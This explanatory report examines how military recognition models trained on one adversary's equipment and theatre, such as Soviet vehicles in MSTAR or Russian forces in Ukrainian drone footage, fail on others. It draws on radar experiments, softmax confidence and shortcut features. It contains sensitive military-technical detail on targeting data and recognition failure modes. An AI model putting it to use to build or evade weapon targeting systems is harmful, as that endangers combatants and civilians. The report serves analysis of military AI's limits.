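# Training-data bias in military intelligence algorithms: models fitted to one adversary and their failure on others

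## What do military recognition models learn, and what does bias in their data mean?

Training-data bias in military intelligence is a mismatch between the examples a recognition model learned from and the conditions in which a force uses it. Armed forces collect more imagery than their analysts can watch, so they use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. The training examples come from wherever a force has pointed its sensors, usually at a few adversaries in a few places. A model that reliably finds one army's tanks on open steppe may do badly at finding another army's tanks in a wooded valley.

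Some military recognition models detect objects, drawing a box around anything in a drone video or satellite picture that resembles a vehicle. Others classify the object in the box. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions detecting small objects, sorting military vehicles into detailed types and classifying vessels as tasks on which such software has shown promise. Radar engineers use the term automatic target recognition (ATR). Much of their data comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along a moving sensor's path and works at night and through cloud. Other models flag people or sites from patterns across several kinds of intelligence.

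Much of this output feeds decision-support systems, which IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. One example is the US Maven Smart System. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, it combines surveillance footage and intelligence reports on a map and leaves the final decision to a human.

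### From image to test score

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA publicly released the radar data set MSTAR in the late 1990s, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes how an airborne radar imaged ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a bulldozer, from almost every compass direction. Each image is labelled with the name of the vehicle in it. The labelled images a model learns from are called its training set.

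War footage comes without labels, so someone has to add them. Alblas and colleagues cut 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and labelled them by hand, using broad classes such as "military truck" and "self-propelled artillery".

Training adjusts a network's internal weights in many small steps so that its answers match the labels more often. Engineers keep back some labelled images as a validation set, to help choose which version of the network to keep, and others as a test set for the final score. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, followed the usual MSTAR procedure, training on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle at which the radar looks down) and testing on 3,203 taken at 15°. A modern network named 99.1% of the test vehicles correctly, averaged over three runs.

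Once a model is in use, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the force has only the test score to go by. That score comes from a finite sample, because no engineer can test every picture a camera might take, and it can change greatly with the sample. Alblas and colleagues ran one ready-made classifier on the three Ukrainian videos, all from the same war, and it was right 81% of the time on one, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They attributed the difference to video quality.

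### Why overfitting and distribution shift are different faults

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. P_train(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image with that label in the conditions where the force collected its examples. P_use(x, y) is the same probability in the conditions where the force uses the model. Engineers fit the model to a finite sample from P_train, but the force cares about its error under P_use.

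Call the model's error rate on the training images E_set, its error rate on fresh images from the same conditions E_train, and its error rate in use E_use. Then, as a matter of arithmetic:

E_use = E_set + (E_train − E_set) + (E_use − E_train)

The difference E_train − E_set measures the effect of overfitting, which is learning details of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. A network might learn a scratch on one photograph, or the exact speckle in one radar image. Overfitting is more likely when the training set is small. Deep learning needs thousands of labelled images to train an ATR model, according to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025). TNO's in-house set of military vehicle pictures from public sources has about 50 per class.

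The difference E_use − E_train is the error added by distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between two sources of data. Adding more images from the old theatre shrinks the error from overfitting towards zero, but it may not change the error from shift at all, because the new images are also samples from P_train.

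Shaya's other experiment used ATRNet-STAR, a data set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a factory area, a city and woodland. The network was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% of the time in the new scenes, so E_train was about 3.2% and E_use 77.2%. Overfitting in the sense above would explain at most 3.2 points of the final error, even if the network made no mistakes on its own training images. The change of scene would explain the other 74 points. The experiment did not test a change of adversary, and the vehicle types were the same throughout.

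A high score on held-out images is some evidence that a network has not overfitted, but it is no evidence that the network will work in a new theatre. Even the evidence against overfitting can be weaker than it seems. Shaya used the held-out images to choose which version of the network to keep, which probably inflated the score slightly. He also warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so a random split puts almost the same picture in both the training and test sets. A network can then appear to generalise when it has only memorised. In MSTAR, only the BMP-2 and the T-72 come in variants, with small differences in equipment such as side skirts. For the other eight types, a network could learn the fittings of a particular vehicle and still score just as well on the test.

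### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x) · P(y|x) or P(y) · P(x|y), and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes. *Shift Happens* credits this scheme to Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. A truck in snow is still a truck, but a network fitted to summer images has had few white backgrounds to learn from. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that in radar, even fairly small changes of viewing angle may alter the dominant scattering centres, the spots on a vehicle that return the strongest echoes. When Shaya trained a network on images of the civilian vehicles taken only at a 15° depression angle, it scored 88.0% on held-out images at that angle and 22.4% at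 60°. An ideal classifier with the correct P(y|x) for every possible image would still give the best available answer after such a change, but real classifiers learn P(y|x) only where they have examples.

Prior-probability shift is a change in the class shares, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a detector might flag 95% of tanks and mistakenly flag 2% of other vehicles (invented figures). Along a front where a tenth of all vehicles are tanks, 84% of its alarms are correct. In a city where one vehicle in a thousand is a tank, fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct, although the detector and the appearance of each class are unchanged. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) includes the general caution that P(y|x) can change while P(x|y) stays fixed.

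A force that knows the new shares can correct for this by multiplying the model's probability for each class by P_use(y)/P_train(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one. This correction does not work for a vehicle type that was absent from the training data, because P_train(y) is zero and there is no probability to rescale.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. Suppose a force trains a model to label vehicles "enemy" or "not enemy", using data from a theatre where only the enemy drives the T-72. In a war where both sides drive it, as Russia and Ukraine do, a T-72 in a picture could belong to either side. If the force had trained the model only to label the tank "T-72", that label would still be correct, and the force would need other evidence to tell whose tank it was. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024)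 gives a similar example from medicine, in which doctors might once have labelled a hazy pattern in chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia but might label it as COVID-19 after 2020. *Shift Happens* rates concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

A new adversary will usually change more than one factor. Its vehicles may look different, appear in different proportions and include types that friendly or neutral forces also own. The textbook categories do not fully settle such cases, because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes, the literature often does not specify what happens to the distributions that a definition leaves out.

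### Two meanings of "bias"

Engineers and diplomats often mean different things by bias in military AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), set out two accounts. In the neutral account, bias is a skew towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A self-driving car trained on data from London will perform better in London, which is not a defect if the car stays there. SIPRI's longer report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, adds the military example of a weapon programmed to attack a specific type of enemy tank, which has a bias that its users want.

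On the value-laden account, bias is wrong in itself and means a system's tendency to treat certain groups of people unfairly, in ways that reflect inequities in society rather than incidental technical error. Blanchard and Bruun say the accounts differ because people who hold the neutral one mostly want systems that work reliably, while the value-laden one grew out of moral and political worry about discrimination in fields such as healthcare and law enforcement.

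From here on, "data bias" means a systematic difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it is used, and "discriminatory bias" means the unfair treatment of groups. A data set can therefore have data bias only relative to a particular use. Footage from eastern Ukraine may suit a model for eastern Ukraine very well but be badly skewed for one that a navy wants to use in the Taiwan Strait.

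In the policy debate, states mostly use "bias" to mean discriminatory bias. Nine of them, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, jointly warned that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities", and the British Ministry of Defence has singled out the risk that skewed data sets will lead to discriminatory outcomes. Much of the reason is that states have raised bias largely in talks on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, where the concern is protecting people, and a weapon that misses enemy tanks seems to be a problem only for the side using it. SIPRI similarly mentions a weapon that fails to detect female combatants because its training images showed only men, but sets such failures aside as operationally undesirable but without humanitarian risk.

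That distinction is hard to maintain for recognition models. The same mismatch can make a model miss an unfamiliar tank or mistake an unfamiliar bus for a tank. Blanchard and Bruun call the underlying problem "transfer-context bias", a mismatch between a model's training and the environment where it is used. Their example is a threat-perception tool that was trained on rural data and may be inaccurate in cities. This is data bias in the neutral sense, regardless of who is harmed.

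### Skewed, poisoned and stale data

A dataset can be skewed even if every image is genuine and every label correct, because it may cover some conditions and leave out others. Such gaps are hard to avoid in war. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that the harsh, adversarial conditions of conflict hinder data collection, so autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing.

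Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a training set. An enemy might, for instance, slip in pictures of its missile launchers labelled "truck". Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, treats such tampering as a national security risk. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, expect adversaries to attack both the data that military systems train on and the data that they analyse in wartime. The second kind of attack, such as feeding a forged image to a working model, causes errors without changing what the model has learned. Skew can produce the same wrong answers as poisoning without any enemy action, so a model's failure abroad is not by itself a sign of tampering.

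Data that was correct when it was recorded can become outdated. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), cited people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation who said the United States had earlier listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, and nobody updated the entry. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and children's play markings, and that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

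The outdated item in Minab was a target record, so the case is not evidence of a badly trained model. But training images also become outdated. SIPRI calls it "data drift" when conditions on the ground change during a long conflict and the original training data no longer matches them, for example because civilians have started to move around differently.

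## Which adversaries and theatres does the training data cover?

Most of the military training data that outsiders can describe shows either Soviet-designed and Russian equipment or the irregular forces that the United States fought in the Middle East. Outsiders know far less about data on Chinese equipment or on war at sea. The biggest collections are secret, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the ministries and companies that own them. The old radar benchmarks are the only collections whose contents outsiders can examine vehicle by vehicle.

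### Two radar benchmarks full of Soviet designs

Nine of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR are Soviet designs, and the tenth is an American bulldozer. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later released SAMPLE, a smaller set that pairs each real radar image with a simulated one of the same vehicle, so that engineers can study how well simulated images substitute for real ones. Five of its ten vehicle types are Soviet and five are American.

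| | Soviet-designed | US-designed |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | 2S1 howitzer, BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, BTR-70 troop carrier, T-72 tank, ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | none |
| Only in MSTAR | BRDM-2 scout car, BTR-60 troop carrier, T-62 tank, ZIL-131 truck | Caterpillar D7 bulldozer |
| Only in SAMPLE | none | M1 tank, M60 tank, M2 infantry fighting vehicle, M35 truck, M548 cargo carrier |

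The choice of vehicles goes back to the Cold War. The United States had acquired Soviet-built vehicles and could fly a radar past them on its own test ranges, which no adversary would have allowed with its own vehicles. No military vehicle in the table entered service after the early 1980s, and none is Chinese. The list is dated but still relevant to an army that faces Russia, since T-72s are fighting in Ukraine. For a force planning for the western Pacific, both sets have little use beyond comparing algorithms.

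### What Project Maven learned from first

US deputy defense secretary Robert Work created Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, in an April 2017 memo. Its first task was to automate the analysis of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in support of the campaign against Islamic State. That July, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the work day to day, said the team was concentrating on 38 classes of object that mattered especially in that campaign.

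The Pentagon has not released the footage, so outsiders can only infer how often each class appears in it. Islamic State had no navy and hardly any aircraft, and its fighters often moved among civilians in pickups and other civilian vehicles. American drones could circle over Iraqi and Syrian towns for hours with little risk. Such footage would teach a model a good deal about people, cars and compounds seen from above by a steady camera, but not much about air-defence batteries or armoured columns.

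Maven may no longer depend on this stock. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* reports that in 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The article calls this labelling foundational to the agency's part of Maven, but does not specify which countries or equipment the labelled images show.

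### What Ukraine has labelled

Ukraine has the best-documented large stock of modern combat footage. On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, offered to let allies train models on it. He described the data as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights (ArmyInform, *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access for Training*, 2026).

The main platform is Avengers Labs. Most of its data comes from Delta, software built by the same team, in which Ukrainian units share drone video and track targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, among the labelled targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on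 five million frames* describes the dataset as a library of Russian forces as they appear on drone cameras, so it is skewed in both adversary and viewpoint.

Coverage within that one theatre seems broad. The footage comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a New York Times report of November 2026, mentions tags as specific as tanks in winter or trucks at night.

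The ministry's list contains only targets. It is unclear whether anyone has also labelled tractors, ambulances and family cars, and a model needs examples of these to avoid mistaking them for targets. The ministry says that a detector trained on the data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time and handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The trade site DroneXL points out that nobody outside the system has audited these numbers. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate, and the 70% figure applies to the same war that supplied the training footage.

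### Frames, videos and hours

Reports differ on whether the Avengers Labs archive holds five million videos or five million frames. UNIAN and Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), both relaying the same New York Times report, give more than five million videos. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* has videos in its headline and frames in its text. The correct unit is frames, since the ministry's own page describes the platform as built around "an annotated dataset of 5 million frames".

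At 30 frames a second, five million consecutive frames would last about 46 hours, but the frames almost certainly come from far more flying than that. If they were spread evenly over 20,000 flights, for instance, each flight would supply 250 frames, or roughly eight seconds of video. However, the ministry has not said how many separate vehicles or scenes the frames show, and neighbouring frames from one clip are nearly identical.

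Some reports also confuse this labelled set with much larger archives of raw video. One of these belongs to OCHI, a Ukrainian system that began in 2022 as a way to show commanders the feeds of nearby drone crews on one screen. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said five or six terabytes of new data arrived every day, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the US research organisation CNA, told International Policy Digest that in December 2024 Ukraine put its collected drone video at roughly two million hours. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, attributes the two million hours to the portal that opened in March and says allies get "direct access" to them, but Fedorov's announcement promised training without direct access.

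Ukraine runs a second training platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026. The ministry's launch announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, lists uses from detecting and classifying aerial targets to steering interceptors towards them. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

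### How firms train without taking the footage

A company that uses Avengers Labs decides which kind of target its weapon should detect. It selects thousands or tens of thousands of images of that target from the platform's menu, UNIAN reports. The company trains its model in an isolated computing environment on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine, and counts the model's false detections and missed targets. When the results are good enough, it can load the model into the computer of an aerial, ground or naval drone, which adds the chosen category, such as "tanks", to the weapon's own menu.

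Ukraine worked in much the same way before Avengers Labs opened. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes companies training guidance software on government computers and taking away only the finished software, which they installed on drones in encrypted form so that Russia could not easily copy it from a wreck. For Avengers Labs, the ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

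Because of these precautions, foreign companies cannot browse the archive, so they cannot easily see what is missing from it. They have the menu's tags and their own models' scores, but those scores come from more Ukrainian footage. The scores estimate E_train and do not show E_use in any other theatre. The head of one company told the New York Times that his model produced fewer than 5% false alarms in training. Slovo i Dilo takes this to mean false positives, whereas UNIAN's wording could also cover missed targets, and neither explains what the 5% is a share of.

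Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026, when it signed a *Joint Declaration of Intent* on AI with Ukraine. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, Livingstone reports. By November, according to the New York Times, 12 British companies were to get access under the first agreement, alongside about 30 Ukrainian companies already using the data. Ukraine doesn't charge for access, but it wants licences for the resulting software. The Russian state outlet Украина.ру, in *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), says that Denmark has also joined, but this lacks independent confirmation. Germany had announced a separate data partnership, based on Delta, in April.

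Britain already plans to use Ukrainian data outside Ukraine. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, a defence source said that the UK was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions". One of the first pilot projects turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that will guard a British defence site against protesters and hostile actors trying to gather intelligence. The UK government says that the project uses Ukrainian data, but does not say which data or how anyone checked that it suits a peacetime base in Britain.

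### A commercial set of undisclosed origin

In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence began offering its own Ukrainian collection. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the collection would contain more than half a million hours of drone footage, with labels for airborne objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The company sells to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Kant also suggested civilian uses, such as parcel delivery and remote sensing.

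He did not disclose where the footage came from. Both armies film with drones and publish some of the footage, so nobody can tell from the public description whose vehicles dominate the dataset or which parts of the front it shows.

Half a million hours and five million frames count different things, so the two figures can't be compared directly. To judge whether either set suited another war, a force would want to know how many different vehicles of each type it contains, and from what height, in which season and with what type of camera they were filmed, but neither owner has published this information.

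### Why the data is skewed

Armed forces film the people they are fighting. Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which collect many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. No one flies fleets of camera drones low over Chinese brigades in peacetime. Western developers make do with satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets, the same article reports. These can show roughly what a vehicle looks like, but not how its crew will alter it once fighting starts.

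Labelling adds to the skew. Developers of AI for Ukrainian drones told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield footage varies widely. One of them, who works for the National Guard and goes by "Walrus", said that cleaning and labelling the data and training the model are the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. An army at war will naturally put that effort into the targets it currently needs to find, and has much less reason to label rare vehicles or those used only by another country's enemy.

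Allies could in principle fill gaps in one another's data, but secrecy hinders sharing. Footage of a strike can reveal where a unit operates and how it chooses its targets, and Walrus called security the primary concern for that reason. Even within one country, data may be scattered. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian forces had accumulated a "zoo" of incompatible software. Volunteers searched social media for pictures of Russian vehicles, and uploaded and labelled much of the data. The government eventually made them use standard tags so that the results could be combined into one data set.

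### Chinese equipment and the sea

No government has published an inventory of its pictures of Chinese military equipment. The United States and its allies surely hold a great many, taken by satellites and by the ships and aircraft that watch Chinese forces in peacetime. Most of these were probably taken from a distance and show undamaged vehicles and vessels that Chinese forces had made little effort to hide.

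The published descriptions of Ukraine's archive mention no Chinese tanks or warships, and the defence ministry's list of labelled targets contains no ships. Ukraine has attacked Russian vessels with naval drones that carry cameras, so it probably has footage of them, whether or not anyone has labelled it.

Warships are easier to photograph than tanks because they spend long periods in harbours that satellites can see. Chinese researchers built the public ship-image dataset HRSC2016 from Google Earth images of harbours, and its classes include the American Nimitz aircraft carrier and Arleigh Burke destroyer. Images of moored ships taken from above are of limited use for training a drone to recognise a destroyer from the front in rain.

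Analysts often say that China has a data shortage of its own. Its army last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, long before small drones routinely filmed attacks. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese defence experts who named data among the obstacles to military AI. Some outsiders suspect that the army also filters the data it has. The evidence is indirect. China's military press has complained for years about exercises staged to make units look good. A model trained on records of such exercises would learn how a scripted opponent behaves.

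Neither claim is based on an inspection of the data by anyone outside China. Experts who want more funding for data have a reason to stress the shortage, and a model that only has to recognise an American destroyer does not need footage of one in battle. China's National University of Defense Technology produced ATRNet-STAR, the radar dataset of civilian vehicles that Shaya used, so its researchers can build large labelled datasets when they have access to the vehicles. If there is a shortage, it is of footage of enemies in combat. The United States has much the same problem with China, since the two armies last fought in Korea in 1953.

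Russia could supply some of the data China lacks. Ukraine fights with American Bradleys and German Leopards, so Russian drones have filmed Western vehicles under attack. UNIAN reports that Russia collects battlefield data for AI, but it is unknown whether Russia shares any with China, Iran or North Korea. Its footage may also be hard to use. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia is still trying to develop a unified system like Delta. Russian forces also relied heavily on Western servers, which made drone video harder to save. The article suggests that China would probably provide storage in return for data or money.

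### Would the Ukrainian data serve in another war?

In CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, Ruslan Prylypko argues that Ukraine has gathered "essentially a universal military dataset". He heads command and control information systems at Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drone forces. He argues that drones filmed the objects in the dataset during real operations, and that the tags are detailed enough for developers to select only the data they need. For example, a developer building an interceptor for Shaheds needs thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles, but doesn't need images of trenches.

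The footage also shows things that a peacetime range does not. Russian crews cover their tanks with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, and the CEPA article warns that a model trained on older pictures may not recognise them as tanks. Украина.ру, which is otherwise sceptical about the project, accepts that the cameras recorded in bad weather, under interference and from unusual angles. Deborah Fairlamb, a defence investor who founded Green Flag Ventures, sees the constant updating as the advantage.

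Kant goes further and claims that the footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type". No single war could provide that. The Ukrainian front has snow, mud, tree lines and ruined towns, but no desert or jungle.

Bondar is more doubtful, and told the New York Times that the data may be less effective in conflicts with different weapons and equipment, as Slovo i Dilo reports. She had already found that Ukrainian developers have trouble reusing data from one part of the front on another. In March 2025 she told Breaking Defense that they often tailor a training set to one sector and one type of drone. Around Bakhmut both sides had dug in, while elsewhere Russia was sending small squads across open ground.

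A reconnaissance drone sees a tank from much higher and farther away than an FPV drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its camera, so footage from one may not suit the other. Even the model of camera can make a difference. A National Guard developer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres are different problems, and that each needs its own training and evaluation.

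According to Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, companies train small models on small data sets and can retrain the models quickly as the battlefield changes. This suggests that no single data set would suit every battlefield. If engineers have to adjust a model for another part of the same front, against the same army, they can hardly expect it to work unchanged against a different army.

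Some parts of the archive would probably be more useful to a new user than others. Pictures of Russian vehicles help only to the extent that the next enemy drives similar ones. Footage of Shahed drones should transfer better, because Iran uses them too. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that in March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that had asked for help against Iranian attacks. A model trained on Ukrainian footage would already have been trained on the shape of the target there, but not on the shape of a Chinese landing ship. Smoke, motion blur and broken-up video could affect a drone's camera feed in any war, and a model might well learn to cope with them from Ukrainian examples. No public test has tried a model trained on this archive against another army's equipment, so how much would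 carry over is still a guess.

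## Why does a model fitted to one adversary fail on another?

Images of a new adversary's forces usually differ from the training images in several ways at once, but researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time, using radar images and civilian aerial pictures. Their experiments give some idea of how large each effect can be, but none of those described below trained a model on one army's vehicles and tested it on another's.

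### Variants of the same vehicle

MSTAR contains three T-72s and three BMP-2s, which differ in equipment such as side skirts. All six vehicles usually appear in both the training and the test images, so a network never has to recognise an unfamiliar T-72. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) left only one T-72 and one BMP-2 in the training set, kept the other eight vehicle types as they were, and tested the network on all six vehicles. They averaged the results over 100 rounds of training.

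The network recognised the T-72 it had trained on 93.44% of the time and the other two 71.59% of the time, so its error rate roughly quadrupled. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. Both figures in each pair come from networks with the same training images, so a shortage of images cannot explain the gap. These are four of the six training conditions, with the vehicles' serial numbers:

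| Vehicle in the training set | Accuracy on that vehicle | Accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 no. 132 | 93.13% | 64.78% (no. 812), 64.95% (no. S7) |
| T-72 no. S7 | 91.00% | 70.92% (no. 132), 84.31% (no. 812) |
| BMP-2 no. 9563 | 77.49% | 60.07% (no. 9566), 60.44% (no. C21) |
| BMP-2 no. C21 | 80.48% | **81.86% (no. 9563)**, 69.82% (no. 9566) |

The cell in bold shows no drop in accuracy. A network trained on BMP-2 C21 recognised 9563 slightly better than it recognised C21, and better than a network trained on 9563 did. But when a network trained on 9563 was tested on C21, accuracy fell by 17 points. A force that has captured a single vehicle cannot know in advance whether it resembles C21 or 9563 in this respect.

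Radar is especially sensitive to small changes of shape. Camus and colleagues found that setting the rear spoilers too high in a computer model of the BTR-60 added echoes to the simulated images that the real vehicle does not produce. A side skirt probably changes an ordinary photograph much less, so the radar results may overstate the problem for drone video. But the cages and improvised armour on Russian tanks in Ukraine change a vehicle's appearance far more than a side skirt does.

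Part of the drop may come from the ground around the vehicles. Each MSTAR vehicle stood in the same place in the training and test images, so testing on a different T-72 probably also meant testing on a different patch of ground, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Camus and colleagues warn that their test covers only two classes. Both are Soviet designs, and the three T-72s share a hull, a turret and a gun. A Chinese Type 99 or an American M1 differs from a T-72 much more than one T-72 differs from another, so it is reasonable to expect a larger loss between armies, although the experiment does not measure it.

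A test between armies would also need different labels. A network whose only tank classes are the T-62 and T-72 can't name an M1 correctly, so the test should check whether it recognises the M1 as a tank. Engineers could run a rough version with public radar data by training a network to separate tanks from trucks on MSTAR's Soviet vehicles, then trying it on the M1, M60 and M35 in SAMPLE. The test would be small because SAMPLE's images cover less than 90 degrees of the circle around each vehicle.

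### Types the model has never seen

Most recognition models are closed-set classifiers, which must assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. The network computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For n classes with scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a network is trained to recognize only the T-72, the BMP-2 and the ZIL-131 truck, and it gives a picture of a Type 99 scores of 4, 1 and 0 (invented figures). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The network therefore assigns a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 94%, to the T-72. It assigns zero probability to the vehicle being anything other than these three, because the formula includes only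 the classes in its training.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. If every score were ten points lower, at −6, −9 and −10, the result would still be 94%. The 94% means only that the T-72 fits much better than the other two options, so a picture that hardly resembles any of the three can get the same confidence as a close match.

In Shaya's experiment with the civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR, a network usually mistook vehicles it had not seen at the test angle for types it had. He trained the network on radar images of 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15° and 60°, and of 10 other types at 15° only. He then tested it at 60°, and repeated the experiment until every type had been among the 10. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the test images of types it had seen only at 15°, and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°. Random guessing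 would have assigned 75% to those 30 types.

The network did better when it was trained on no images of vehicles at 60°, reaching the 22.4% accuracy mentioned earlier with the same number of training images per type. Shaya suspects that the network trained with some 60° images had learned to treat the look of a steep angle as evidence for the 30 types. He describes the resulting errors as confident, but he counted only which types the network predicted and did not measure its confidence.

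Armies are often in a similar position because they can image their own vehicles from every angle but an adversary's from only a few. If the effect carries over to military vehicles, a model would tend to mistake an enemy vehicle at an unfamiliar angle for a friendly one. The model's good results on friendly vehicles would also hide the problem. In Shaya's test, the network still named the 30 familiar types correctly 68.6% of the time at 60°.

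Despite the softmax example, a network can be less sure about strange vehicles than about familiar ones. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) trained a network on five types of vehicle and tested it on three more, choosing the five at random from a set that included the T-72, the BMP-2 and a pickup. When they compared a known vehicle with an unknown one, the known vehicle had the higher top probability about 95% of the time in ordinary images and 92% in thermal ones. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning, and a force could set a threshold below which an analyst takes over.

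However, all those images came from a single collection, so the main difference between them was the vehicle type. The warning was also weaker for distant vehicles, at 90% and 86% for images taken from 3,000 metres. Confidence becomes less trustworthy when the conditions change as well as the vehicle type. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, review earlier experiments on ordinary photographs in which engineers had adjusted models so that their stated confidence matched how often they were right. Even a mild change in the images broke that match, and in some experiments models became more confident as the distortion got worse.

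### Backgrounds that give away the answer

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the object. MSTAR contains many of them because its vehicles did not move between the training and test flights. If the only BTR-70 stood on damp grass, a network could learn to recognize it by the grass and still label every test image of it correctly.

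To measure how well a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it, Shaya blacked out the middle of each MSTAR image, removing the vehicle and leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested only on these frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the network was instead shown only the vehicle and the area immediately around it, it was right 98.5% of the time. The vehicle is therefore enough for a high score, and the ground next to it is nearly enough.

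This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network given both might still rely on the vehicle. According to Shaya's review, Belloni and colleagues tested this by blacking out the background in test images for a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle (27%). Part of the fall could be because the training data contained nothing like an image with a black surround. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the background with ground from other images, and accuracy still dropped to between 50% and 60%.

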